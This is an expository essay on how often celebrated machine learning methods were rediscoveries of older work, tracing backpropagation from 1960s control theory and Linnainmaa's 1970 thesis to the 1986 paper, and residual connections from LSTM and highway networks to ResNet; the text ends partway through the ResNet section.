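# How often celebrated machine learning breakthroughs were rediscoveries of older ideas

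## What counts as a rediscovery

In machine learning, a program improves at a task by adjusting its internal numbers to fit examples. Many of the field's best-known methods closely resemble work that others published years or decades earlier. One example is backpropagation, which nearly all of modern AI depends on. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a master's student in Helsinki, described in a Finnish-language thesis an efficient way to work out how each step of a long calculation affects the result. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made essentially the same procedure famous under the name backpropagation, as a way to train neural networks.

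Historians want to know whether the idea spread from Helsinki to the 1986 paper or whether people found it more than once. Forecasters, who try to estimate when AI will gain new abilities, want to know whether old papers can help them predict advances. If big advances usually stay in print for years before anyone takes them up, the next one may already be published, and the lag (the years between an idea's first publication and the result that made it famous, sixteen in this case) is a kind of warning time. But if the old papers only look similar in hindsight, nobody who read them in advance would have learned much. The answer depends heavily on what "the same idea" means, which people who argue about who published first often leave vague.

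### Networks, weights and gradients

A neural network is a long formula, organized in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the totals (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes the new list to the next layer. The first layer receives the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer's output is the network's answer.

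About the smallest example that shows everything is a network with two layers and one weight in each. Let the input be 2, the first weight 0.5 and the second weight 1. The first layer computes 0.5 × 2 = 1, which the bend leaves unchanged because it is positive. The second layer computes 1 × 1 = 1. Suppose the right answer was 3. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (1 − 3)² = 4.

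Training changes the weights to lower the loss. To find out which way to change them, we can raise the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51. The output rises to 1.02 and the loss falls by about 0.08, to 3.92, so the loss falls about 8 times as fast as this weight rises. The same test on the second weight gives a factor of about 4. The gradient is the list of these rates, here (−8, −4), which are negative because the loss falls as the weights rise. We then move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, for example by 0.05 times the size of its rate. The first weight becomes 0.9 and the second 1.2, the output becomes 2.16, and the loss drops from 4 to about 0.71. Engineers train the largest current models in roughly this way, repeating these steps over a great many examples.

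Nudging weights is a very inefficient way to compute the gradient, because it takes one extra run of the network for every weight, and large models have billions. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward sweep through the layers, which is why it matters so much who had it and when.

### How alike are the two methods?

We compare an old method with a famous one by writing both in the same notation. If renaming the symbols turns one into the other, they are the *same computation*. If we also have to fix a setting at a particular value, one is a *special case* of the other. If the formulas still differ but the methods work for the same reason, they have a *shared principle*. If only their descriptions sound alike, we class the match as *resemblance only*.

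These four degrees are easier to see outside machine learning, where fewer reputations are at stake. In *Re-inventing Willis*, Simkin and Roychowdhury traced the history of a family of random-growth models, in many of which whatever is already big grows faster. One of the oldest is an urn model that Andrei Markov studied in 1907. The urn starts with one white ball and one black. You draw a ball at random, put it back along with another of the same colour, and repeat. Eggenberger and Polya published the same computation in 1923, and the model now carries Polya's name.

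In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed a model of how an author writes a book. With probability α the next word is new to the book. Otherwise it repeats an old word, and a word that has appeared K times among the first N has a (1 − α)K/N chance of coming next. If α is zero and the words are colours, this is Markov's urn, so Markov had a special case of Simon's model. But Simon wanted to explain a power law, in which the number of words that appear K times falls off as a fixed power of K, and people wanted his model for the same reason. Markov's urn doesn't produce a power law, because after any number of draws every mix of white and black is equally likely.

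In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published a model of growing networks under the name "preferential attachment". In its simplest version, every new link joins a new node to an old one, which is chosen with probability proportional to the number of links it already has. That amounts to Simon's rule with α = 1/2. The power law survives in this case, and Simon's formula for the exponent, 1 + 1/(1 − α), gives 3, the value that Barabási and Albert derived. Simkin and Roychowdhury reasonably count this model as a rediscovery of Simon's. Special cases vary widely, so it is always worth checking whether one leaves out the part of the original that mattered.

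Two other models from the same family share a principle but use different equations. In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule wanted to explain why most biological genera contain few species while a few contain very many. In his model, the number of genera falls exponentially with age while the size of a genus grows exponentially with age, and together these give a power law. In David Champernowne's 1953 model of incomes, people step at random up and down a ladder of income bands, each a fixed percentage above the last. The number of people falls exponentially with the rung while income rises exponentially with it, which again gives a power law. Simkin and Roychowdhury call the two models "similar, but not identical".

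Small differences in the algebra can decide whether a method works. In Yule's model, new genera appear at a constant rate per genus, and the resulting exponent can take any value above 1. If they instead appear at a constant rate per species, the model becomes equivalent to Simon's, but the exponent is always above 2. That version could not have fit Yule's botanical data, which needed an exponent of about 1.5.

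Mere resemblance is the weakest degree of rediscovery and probably the most common. Democritus held that matter consists of indivisible particles, but nobody could have worked out the weight of a chlorine atom from that idea. LITFL's *Stigler's Law of Eponymy*, an entry in a medical website's dictionary of eponyms, quotes a 1916 address in which the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead distinguished stating an idea from discovering it: "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." Historians of science disparagingly call the habit of finding modern ideas in every old text "precursoritis".

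### What did the later authors know?

Whether something counts as a rediscovery depends on how the two works are related as well as how similar they are. Later authors may find again something that the field had forgotten or never noticed. Two groups may find the same thing at about the same time. Or later authors may know the earlier work and build on it, and where documents show this influence, the two works belong to one lineage.

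Some researchers knowingly reuse older mathematics, while others re-invent it. In 1916 the physicist Marian Smoluchowski wrote down equations for particles in a liquid that collide, stick together and form larger clumps. Much later, Pushkin and Aref applied such equations to bank mergers and cited the earlier research. Kim and colleagues arrived at nearly the same mathematics for networks whose nodes merge, and Simkin and Roychowdhury class that work as a re-invention. A single paper can also reuse one earlier idea and re-invent another. Broadbent and Hammersley, who founded the modern theory of percolation (how a fluid moves through a porous material), did not know that the chemist Paul Flory had already developed the theory while studying polymers. However, they knew and cited the nineteenth-century work of Galton and Watson on the extinction of family names, which uses closely related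 mathematics.

In the cases that follow, a method counts as a strict rediscovery only if an older work already in print contained the same computation or a special case of it, and the later authors were unaware of that work. If two groups published at about the same time, it is a multiple discovery. If the later authors cited the older method and improved it, it is inheritance, even if the improved version became much more famous.

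The second half of the test, that the later researchers did not know the older work, is needed because likeness alone would count too many cases as rediscoveries. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021), a widely used textbook, presents linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data, as a neural network. Statisticians have fitted lines by least squares since the early 1800s, so on likeness alone one could claim that neural networks are two centuries old. But neural networks were not a rediscovery of regression, because the people who built them had learned regression as students.

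Simkin and Roychowdhury use a stricter test in one respect, requiring a rediscovery to reach the same result by the same route. They show that Yule's and Simon's models are two ways of looking at the same thing, but they don't count Simon's as a rediscovery because the mathematical route was different. That seems too strict for machine learning. Two derivations that end in the same algorithm give you the same program, and a forecaster cares about the program. A different route is still useful as evidence of independent discovery, since people who copy an idea tend to copy its derivation too.

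Rediscovery is hard to prove. A missing citation doesn't show that a researcher was unaware of earlier work, because ideas also travel through lectures and conversation. Researchers' memories aren't much help either. Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to find out who first connected random graphs with branching processes (the mathematics of family trees). They wrote to Richard Durrett, whose book discusses the connection. Durrett had learned of it from Harry Kesten, and Kesten referred them to David Aldous, who pointed to a 1990 paper by Richard Karp. Karp replied that he might have been the first, but another web search found a 1985 paper with the connection in its title. Calling a paper the first in this subject therefore means that it is the earliest anyone has found so far.

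### Merton's multiples and Stigler's law

The sociologist Robert Merton gave this subject most of its vocabulary. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) used "multiples" for similar discoveries that scientists make independently, whether almost at once or years apart. A "single" is a discovery that only one person or team ever makes. Merton thought multiples were the normal case. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog at the University of Turku, quotes his 1961 hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so singles need special explanation. One supporting example is the physicist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again.

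The hypothesis is plausible but very hard to test, because once a result is in print, most of the people who might have found it independently read it instead. Merton also admitted that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed. This gap matters a lot for forecasting, since a discovery that two people made may look inevitable when it actually depended on how many were trying.

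Merton's distinction between making a discovery and getting other scientists to absorb it is more useful for the cases ahead. A published result can go unnoticed among everything else in print, and then someone has to publish it again, which is what Merton meant by rediscovery. The work of the second, third and fourth discoverers is therefore not wasted, since each makes it more likely that researchers in the field will notice the result.

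In 1980, the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed a law that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He named it after himself as a joke and credited Merton with the idea. Garfield (1983) repeats some of Stigler's examples in *What's in a Name?*. Lagrange presented Laplace transforms before Laplace began his career. Simon Gray published Giffen's paradox before Giffen was born, and nobody has found it in Giffen's own writings.

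Stigler's explanation is that scientists, not historians, choose the names, usually at some distance in time and place from the person they are honouring, and that they reward general merit. Machine learning mostly prefers descriptive names, but citations can drift in a similar way. Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, observed that the standard reference for a concept is often its first publication but may instead be a much-cited paper by someone else. Three years before the famous backpropagation paper appeared, he also hoped that fast communication and better search tools would make such mistakes rarer.

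Stigler's law concerns misplaced credit, which can occur without a rediscovery. A method can carry the wrong name even though everyone who built on it knew where it came from. A misnamed method is therefore a reason to look for a rediscovery, but not evidence of one.

There is also a reasonable case for crediting someone other than the first discoverer. Laurence and Moon reported a hereditary syndrome in 1866, but it attracted little attention until Biedl described it again in 1922. It now carries all three names. Garfield reports the view that credit should go to whoever established a discovery's significance, since without a champion the original discoverer might have stayed unknown anyway. The surgeon Mark Ravitch, quoted by LITFL, said that a physician who persuades colleagues to adopt a procedure matters more to the sick than one who devised it earlier and persuaded nobody. That standard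 is fair for awarding honours but poorly suited to measuring how long an idea was available, because it leaves out the years before the idea was recognised.

Being first to publish an idea, first to make it work and first to convince the world of it are different achievements, and they can belong to three different people. George Cayley published the principles of the fixed-wing aeroplane in 1809 and 1810. The Wright brothers, who knew of his work, flew one in 1903. Many Europeans doubted the reports, and in 1906 Parisians hailed Alberto Santos-Dumont as the first to fly. The aeroplane was almost a century old by then if we date it from Cayley's publication, but only three years old if we date it from the Wrights' flight.

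## Backpropagation: found repeatedly between 1960 and 1986

Since the late 1980s, people have kept finding earlier inventors of backpropagation. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) quotes the engineer Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who traced parts of the method to a 1969 control-theory textbook and a 1951 statistical technique, and said its earliest form "has probably not yet been found". The method is short enough to compare line by line across these works. Most of the people involved also told interviewers what they had read and why they, or their colleagues, hesitated.

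### One backward sweep

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. (A unit is one position in a layer, and hidden units are those between the input and the output.) The inputs are 2 and 1. The first hidden unit has weights 0.5 and 1, so its total is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. The second has weights 1 and −1, so its total is 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1. Both totals are positive, so a function that replaces negative numbers with zero doesn't change them. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4.

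We now work backwards from the loss, which changes 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 times as fast as the output. This number is the output's error signal. Each output weight multiplies a hidden value, so its rate is the error signal times that value, which is −4 × 2 = −8 for the first weight and −4 × 1 = −4 for the second. Each hidden unit affects the output through its output weight, so its error signal is the output's error signal times that weight, which is −4 × 1 = −4 for the first unit and −4 × (−1) = 4 for the second. Multiplying these signals by the inputs gives rates of −8 and −4 for the first unit's weights and 8 and 4 for the second's, which completes the gradient. Nudging the first weight, as in the earlier example, also gives −8.

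In a network of any depth, the hidden units' error signals follow one equation:

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

Here δⱼ is the error signal of unit j, aⱼ is the unit's total, and f′(aⱼ) is the slope of its nonlinear function at that total. The sum runs over every unit k that j feeds, and wₖⱼ is the weight from j to k. The rate for any weight is the error signal of the unit it leads to times the value it carries.

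In the example the slope was 1 for both hidden units. If a unit instead switches from 0 to 1 at a threshold, its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined. No error signal gets past such a unit, so the weights before it never change. This problem stopped researchers throughout the 1960s.

Nudging each weight in turn would be practical for a network with six weights. But NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski trained in the 1980s to read English text aloud, had 18,629 weights, so nudging would take 18,629 extra forward runs for a single gradient. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe, who complained in 1982 that people commonly assumed a gradient normally took one extra run per variable. Wolfe wrote that, with some care, computing a function and its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times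 as much computation as the function alone. Griewank gets a factor of 3 by counting multiplications. On those figures, nudging would have taken between 6,000 and 12,000 times as much computation as backpropagation for NETtalk, turning a day's training into 17 to 34 years. The backward sweep needs more memory, though, because in its simplest form the computer must keep every intermediate value from the forward run.

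### The control engineers' version

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering something, such as an aircraft, at the lowest cost. Its practitioners had the same recursion by the early 1960s. Let x be the state of the system, u the control (how far the pilot opens the throttle, for instance) and f(x, u) the rate at which the state changes. Over a short time step dt,

x(t + dt) = x(t) + f(x(t), u(t)) dt

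Suppose the cost depends on where the system ends up. Let λ(t) be the rate at which the final cost changes if we nudge the state at time t. A nudge at time t reaches the next step multiplied by 1 + fₓ dt, where fₓ is the rate at which f changes with x. Therefore

λ(t) = λ(t + dt) × (1 + fₓ dt)

This is the network equation with time steps in place of layers and controls in place of weights. Each λ is the next λ multiplied by the effect of this step's state on the next step's, as each layer's error signals come from those of the layer after it. As dt approaches zero, the recursion becomes the differential equation −dλ/dt = λfₓ, which engineers solve backwards from the final moment. They call λ the adjoint or costate, and the technique the adjoint method. Suppose a car loses a tenth of its speed to friction each second, and the outcome being measured is its final speed. Each one-second step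 back multiplies λ by 0.9, so a small change in speed ten seconds before the end has about 35% of the effect of the same change at the end.

Henry Kelley published gradient formulas of this kind in 1960, and Arthur Bryson followed in 1961. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived them using only the chain rule, the calculus rule for multiplying rates of change along a chain of steps. In *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (1990), Dreyfus pointed out that training a neural network is a standard control problem if all the training examples are joined into one large network. He concluded that neural-network researchers had "rediscovered" the Kelley-Bryson formulas. Dreyfus had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the algebra supports it.

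The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raises the main reservation in *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014). He notes that the 1960s methods passed derivatives from each stage to the one before it, and that the researchers who developed them didn't discuss connections that skip stages or the computation saved when most connections are missing. He allows that both points may have seemed obvious to them. Neither omission matters for a plain layered network.

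Neural-network researchers have mostly conceded the point. Yann LeCun, one of the later discoverers, wrote in 1988 that some of the control algorithms were so close to backpropagation that one could credit it to the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin. Pearlmutter, in *Automatic Differentiation*, groups Bryson's 1962 work with the 1986 paper because in both cases people worked out the backward calculation by hand. He contrasts both with Bert Speelpenning's 1980 software, which derived that calculation automatically for other programs.

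### Linnainmaa's rounding errors

Seppo Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors, not trying to improve anything by gradient descent. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so each step of a long calculation adds a small error, and he wanted to know how much these errors distort the final answer. Griewank reports that, by Linnainmaa's own account, he thought of the method one sunny afternoon in 1970, in a park in Copenhagen. Linnainmaa was a student in Helsinki, and heavy computing jobs from there had to go to a large IBM machine in Copenhagen.

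Linnainmaa gave each intermediate result uⱼ an impact factor ūⱼ, the rate at which the final answer changes when uⱼ changes. The total distortion is then roughly the sum of every rounding error times its impact factor. To find the factors, he started at the end and worked back:

ūⱼ = Σᵢ ūᵢ dᵢⱼ

The sum runs over the later steps i that use uⱼ directly, and dᵢⱼ is the rate at which step i's result changes with uⱼ. If the intermediate results are the totals in a neural network, dᵢⱼ is wᵢⱼ f′(aⱼ), and the formula becomes the backpropagation equation. Linnainmaa's version is more general because a step can be a division or a sine as well as a weighted sum, and any later step can use any earlier result. Programmers now call it the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. The survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) describes backpropagation as "essentially equivalent" to the reverse mode applied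 to a network and its error function.

The usual claim about Linnainmaa's thesis holds up, but the thesis had nothing to do with neural networks, and he didn't promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients. He published some of it in English in 1976, but Griewank reports that it drew little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s.

Other people kept finding the reverse mode in the meantime. Griewank credits Ostrowski, a chemical engineer, with using it about five years before Linnainmaa, and also mentions work on electronic circuits in the 1960s. In the summer of 1987, a year after backpropagation became famous, a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory challenged Griewank to name a function whose gradient takes much more computation than the function itself. Griewank rediscovered the reverse mode while working on the problem.

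Shun'ichi Amari's 1967 work also appears on many lists of precursors, but it had less in common with backpropagation. Training a network by gradient descent requires an efficient way to compute the gradient and a rule for using it to adjust the weights. Amari's work had the rule, since he proposed using gradient descent to reduce the errors of nonlinear systems with several stages. Schmidhuber lists him among those who discussed that idea, but names Linnainmaa as apparently the first to describe an explicit, efficient backward sweep for arbitrary networks. On that account, Amari's method shared only the principle of gradient descent with backpropagation, though Rumelhart was more generous and accepted it as a separate discovery.

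### Werbos and his committee

Paul Werbos was the first of these people to want the method for neural networks and to see that it would work for them. He adapted it from Sigmund Freud's idea that an emotional charge flows backwards along mental associations, from an effect to its cause, and replaced the charge with derivatives.

As a doctoral student at Harvard, Paul Werbos made backpropagation one part of a larger design for an intelligent system. He presented the design to his thesis committee in 1972, he recalls in Mind Matters' *The National Science Foundation and Advancement in Artificial* (2022). The committee told him to write his thesis on a piece they could understand. He says in Mind Matters' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021) that "they didn't believe backpropagation at first". So he wrote a 20-page paper only on training multilayer networks. He told Olazaran that a Harvard scientist then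 agreed that the method was clear and would work, but thought it too slight for a doctorate.

By Werbos's account, one of the doubters was Yu-Chi "Larry" Ho, who had written the 1969 control-theory textbook with Bryson. Ho had already published nearly the same equations, but if the story is right, he did not accept them when Werbos, then a student, brought them to him as a way to train neurons. He may have doubted Werbos more than the mathematics, since Werbos had just spent three months on a course project that failed, and Ho wanted theorems first. Werbos cited related control-theory work in his thesis and later wrote that he could have derived his method from it, but had found it easier to prove the method directly.

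The political scientist Karl Deutsch helped Werbos save his degree. Deutsch had a model of nationalism and social communication that, according to Werbos, ten graduate students had failed to fit to real data. Werbos fitted it with backpropagation, under the name "dynamic feedback", and graduated in 1974 with a thesis called *Beyond Regression*, which contained only a preliminary discussion of neural networks. In 1975 he gave a copy to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, who let it get buried under other papers and later wondered whether he would have noticed it if the title had mentioned neural networks. A 1978 article announced the method but had no room for the appendix explaining it. Schmidhuber dates the first published application to neural networks to a conference paper that Werbos gave in 1981 and published in 1982.

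Werbos believes that the idea then spread by word of mouth. He told Olazaran that in 1981 he had asked Charles Smith, an official who could fund research, to support a project on backpropagation in neural networks. Smith turned him down and later helped fund the group in which Rumelhart worked. Werbos also remembered a party near Harvard where a stranger had already heard that someone was writing a thesis on a way to calculate every derivative in a single pass. Rumelhart firmly denied any influence and told Olazaran that he had not heard of Werbos until well after publishing. Olazaran treats the claim as an unproven allegation, which seems right.

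### Rumelhart, Parker, LeCun and the 1986 paper

Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, arrived at backpropagation indirectly in 1982. He knew the work of Frank Rosenblatt, who built early trainable networks called perceptrons. In 1962 Rosenblatt had tried to send error signals back to hidden units using rules of thumb, and called this a "back-propagating error-correction procedure". Rumelhart also knew Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff's rule for training a single layer, which changes each weight in proportion to the error times the input.

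Rumelhart extended that rule to hidden layers by treating the units as linear, working out the derivatives, and then making the units smooth and nonlinear again. He realized only afterwards that his method was gradient descent. This indirect derivation is decent evidence that he found the method independently, because anyone who had learned it from Werbos or Bryson would have started from the chain rule.

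At least two other people developed similar ideas. According to Rumelhart, David Parker in the United States had his at about the same time, and published it in 1985. LeCun published his version in France that year. Rumelhart thought Parker's version was closer to his own than LeCun's was. Olazaran found no open dispute among the three groups.

In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented backpropagation as "a new learning procedure" in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They replaced Rosenblatt's switch with a smooth S-shaped curve, o = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is a unit's total input and o is its output. The curve's slope is o(1 − o), so the computer can calculate it from the output it already has with little extra work. The slope peaks at 0.25 when the output is 0.5 and falls towards zero as the output nears 0 or 1. Training therefore mostly changes units whose outputs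 are near 0.5, but multiplying by such small slopes at every layer also contributes to the vanishing gradient.

The group also showed what hidden units could learn. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton describes his part as helping to introduce backpropagation and showing that it learned good representations for words. LeCun, who had his own claim to the algorithm, judged in 1988 that "the concepts are new, if not the algorithm".

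### Why able people passed it over

The standard model neuron of the 1950s and 1960s was an on-off switch. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had introduced it in 1943, on the view that real nerve cells either fire or don't. Widrow and Hoff could train a single unit by measuring the error before the switch. They could not do the same with a hidden layer, because nobody knew what values its units should have, and they gave up after years of trying. Widrow later said that they would have "given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop". He said that backpropagation needs smooth units, and that nobody knew anything about it in those days.

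Werbos saw that the units had to be smooth, and in about 1971 he took the idea to Marvin Minsky at MIT. Minsky and Seymour Papert had recently published *Perceptrons*, which proved strict limits on single-layer networks and expressed doubt that anyone would find a good way to train deeper ones. To justify a smooth unit, Werbos brought recordings from a physiology textbook that showed nerve cells firing in volleys of varying strength. Werbos remembers Minsky answering that everybody knew a neuron was a 1-0 device, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise.

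Minsky gave different reasons when Olazaran interviewed him. He remembered Werbos's idea, but he called it trivial and said he hadn't considered it practical. He said it needed about 100,000 repetitions and "cannot learn anything difficult". He also expected it to get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights where every small change increases the loss even though a much better setting exists elsewhere.

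Some of this pessimism may have come from experience with a weaker method. Minsky had once built a learning program, the "jitters" machine, which Werbos described as estimating one derivative at a time by changing a variable and watching the result. Nudging variables this way takes a lot of computation, and the program's failure was little evidence against backpropagation.

Minsky was right that training is slow but wrong about difficult problems, as today's AI systems show. Local minima have also turned out to do little harm in large networks. Minsky's remark that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow is harder to accept, although limited compute did hold back other ideas. Papert told Olazaran that the 1986 experiments were so small that anybody could have run them in the 1960s. But he also argued that the method had always been common knowledge, which Widrow's years of failure contradict.

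Hinton's resistance is the most instructive, because he wanted neural networks to succeed. When Rumelhart explained backpropagation to him in 1982, Hinton argued that it wouldn't work. His first argument, from Rosenblatt's book, was that two hidden units with identical starting weights receive identical error signals and stay identical, so the second adds nothing. The standard remedy is to start from random weights. His second argument was that the method would get stuck in local minima, so it wasn't worth investigating. He then tried it to look for an obscure effect in which a network quickly relearns something it has partly forgotten, but the effect didn't appear and he lost interest.

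Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units that he had developed with Sejnowski. Its learning rule was elegant but very slow. Sejnowski tried backpropagation in 1983 and found it about ten times faster. Even Rumelhart was lukewarm about backpropagation. At a meeting that year, he had slides ready for a talk on it but gave a talk on a different method, for which he also had slides.

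Hinton returned to backpropagation after spending more than a year trying to improve Boltzmann machines, which also got stuck. He asked for volunteers among his students, but they refused, saying that real neurons send only bits, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend. His first test network had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and it had to turn on the output that matched whichever input was on. He expected the hidden units to give each of the eight patterns its own three-digit binary code. He didn't find those codes in the weights and decided that the method had failed again. Then he saw that the error was zero. The network had solved the problem with intermediate values that a Boltzmann machine's on-off units could not represent.

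### The Honda Prize dispute

In September 2019 the Honda Foundation awarded Hinton its annual prize. Its press release, *The Honda Prize 2019 Awarded to Dr. Geoffrey Hinton* (2019), listed backpropagation among the technologies Hinton "has created" and dated its introduction to his work with collaborators in 1986.

Schmidhuber objected the following April in a 6,300-word critique, as Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* reports. He counted six false or misleading attributions in the release and argued that Honda had credited Hinton with "fundamental inventions of others whom he did not cite". His general rule, which he set out in 2015, is that inventors should get credit for inventing and popularizers for popularizing, and that anyone who reinvents something and later learns of the original must say so. Schmidhuber's team has a large stake in how the field assigns credit, but the rule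 is reasonable, and his dates for backpropagation agree with other people's.

Hinton replied on Reddit that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that press reports saying he had were "completely wrong". He wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields. He said that he and his 1986 co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history. Hinton claimed only to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and he thought this demonstration had made it popular.

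The two men agree about who came first on backpropagation, and by Hinton's own account, Honda's wording was wrong. They still disagree about whether the 1986 authors did enough to correct the record once they knew. Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point*, recounts how the quarrel resumed in October 2024, when Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

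In a 1995 interview, Rumelhart readily acknowledged at least three independent discoveries of backpropagation, perhaps more, and mentioned the control theorists, Amari and Werbos. He conceded that "maybe we should have done better scholarship", but thought the others had done little with the idea, whereas his group had seen what it was good for. That is fair to the control engineers, who had no interest in neural networks, but less fair to Werbos, who also saw what the method was good for and spent a decade failing to interest anyone in it.

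### Rediscovery, with some inheritance

The 1986 paper meets the strict test for a rediscovery because earlier publications contained the same computation, and both Rumelhart and Hinton said they had not known of them. But its relation to earlier work varies by precursor.

| Earlier work | Likeness to the 1986 method | Relation to the 1986 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Widrow and Hoff, about 1960 | Special case, with no hidden layer | Lineage: Rumelhart set out to extend it |
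| Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus, 1960–62 | Same computation for layered networks | Rediscovery |
| Rosenblatt, 1962 | Resemblance only: error signals without derivatives | Lineage: Rumelhart knew it |
| Amari, 1967 | Shared principle: gradient descent through several stages | Too different to count |
| Linnainmaa, 1970 (in English, 1976) | Same computation, in a more general form | Rediscovery |
| Werbos, 1974 and 1982 | Same computation | Rediscovery, unless word of mouth reached Rumelhart |
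| Parker and LeCun, 1985 | Same computation or very close to it | Multiple discovery |

The lag depends on which row we start from. It is 26 years from Kelley's formulas and 16 from Linnainmaa's thesis, but only about four from the printed version of Werbos's conference paper, the first to apply the full method to neural networks. For most of the longer period, the equations were available, but nobody had published the suggestion that they could be used on a neural network if its switches were replaced by smooth curves.

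## Residual connections: from recurrent networks to ResNet

Networks with dozens of layers used to train badly, and adding more layers often made them worse, even though backpropagation can in principle train a network of any depth. Residual connections, which add a layer's input unchanged to its output, removed most of this difficulty. They became famous in December 2015 with ResNet, an image-recognition network by Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research. Schmidhuber (2025), in *Who invented deep residual learning?*, describes the ResNet paper as the most cited scientific article of the century. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, count the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a residual network.

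Schmidhuber traces residual connections to his own group, beginning with a 1991 thesis by his student Sepp Hochreiter and continuing through a recurrent network the two published in 1997 to the "highway networks" of May 2015. Each design can be written in a line or two of algebra, so the claim is fairly easy to check.

### Multiplying a hundred numbers

On its way back through a network, the error signal picks up a factor at every layer. With one unit per layer, the backpropagation equation reduces to

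δₗ = f′(aₗ) × w × δₗ₊₁

where l is the layer's number. The factor is the unit's slope times the weight that leads out of it, and after 100 layers the signal contains the product of 100 such factors. If each is 0.9, about 0.003% of the signal remains. If each is 0.99, about 37% remains, and if each is exactly 1, all of it does. Factors above 1 are harmful too, since a hundred factors of 1.1 make the signal about 14,000 times larger.

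When the product is tiny, the early layers get a gradient close to zero, so training hardly changes them. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. The S-shaped units in the 1986 backpropagation paper have a maximum slope of 0.25, so a weight has to be at least 4 to keep the gradient from shrinking.

The problem showed up early in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their hidden values back into themselves at the next step. If we write out the steps one after another, we get a deep network with the same weights in every layer, so a 100-word sentence produces 100 layers. Hochreiter diagnosed the vanishing gradient in these networks in his German-language diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich.

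His remedy follows from the equation. To keep the signal the same size, the slope times the weight must equal 1 at every step. The simplest way to arrange this is to use a unit with no bend in its function, so that its slope is always 1, and connect it to itself with a weight of 1. Its value c then carries over from one step to the next, and the network only adds to it:

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

This is the core of the 1997 network, long short-term memory or LSTM. Here gₜ is the new content at step t, and iₜ is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the data and uses to scale a signal. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins later added a "forget gate", rₜ, so that the network could also clear its memory. Apart from the choice of letters, *Residual LSTM* (2017) gives the standard update as

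cₜ = rₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

Forget gates bring back a factor that can be less than 1, so Gers and colleagues proposed starting them with a bias that helps the network carry information over long stretches early in training.

### From time steps to layers

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, applied the same device to ordinary layered networks and named the LSTM as their inspiration. Their layer computes

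output = T(x) · H(x) + C(x) · x

where x is the layer's input, H(x) is what a plain layer would compute, and T and C are gates. T controls how much of the new result goes into the output, and C how much of the old input. In their experiments they set C to 1 − T, which makes the output a weighted average of new and old. If x is 2, H(x) is 0.5 and T is 0.1, the output is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.85.

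They started training with T small, so that each layer mostly copied its input. In their full paper that July, *Training Very Deep Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) suggested starting biases of −1, −2 and −3 for image networks of about 10, 20 and 30 layers. When the bias alone sets the gate, these give carry weights C of about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95.

Their main experiment compared highway and plain networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on images of handwritten digits. They gave both types about 5,000 weights per layer and tried 100 random training settings for each. The plain networks did very well at 10 and 20 layers but much worse at 50 and 100. The highway networks did about as well at 100 layers as at 10, and their loss at 100 layers was less than a hundredth of the plain networks' loss. In pilot runs, training did not stall even with more than 1,000 layers.

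The group had shown that very deep networks could be trained, but not yet that extreme depth made them more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, their best 19-layer network mislabelled 7.54% of the test images and a 32-layer one mislabelled 8.80%. The comparison puts the deeper network at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it had only about half as many weights.

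### ResNet

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported that their plain 34-layer network had a higher training error than their plain 18-layer one on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. This was puzzling because if we add 16 layers to a trained 18-layer network and each new layer copies its input, the resulting 34-layer network gives exactly the same answers. A deeper network should therefore never have to do worse on its training data. They called this worsening with depth the degradation problem and suggested that training has trouble finding weights that make a stack of nonlinear layers copy its input.

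Their solution was to make copying the default:

output = H(x) + x

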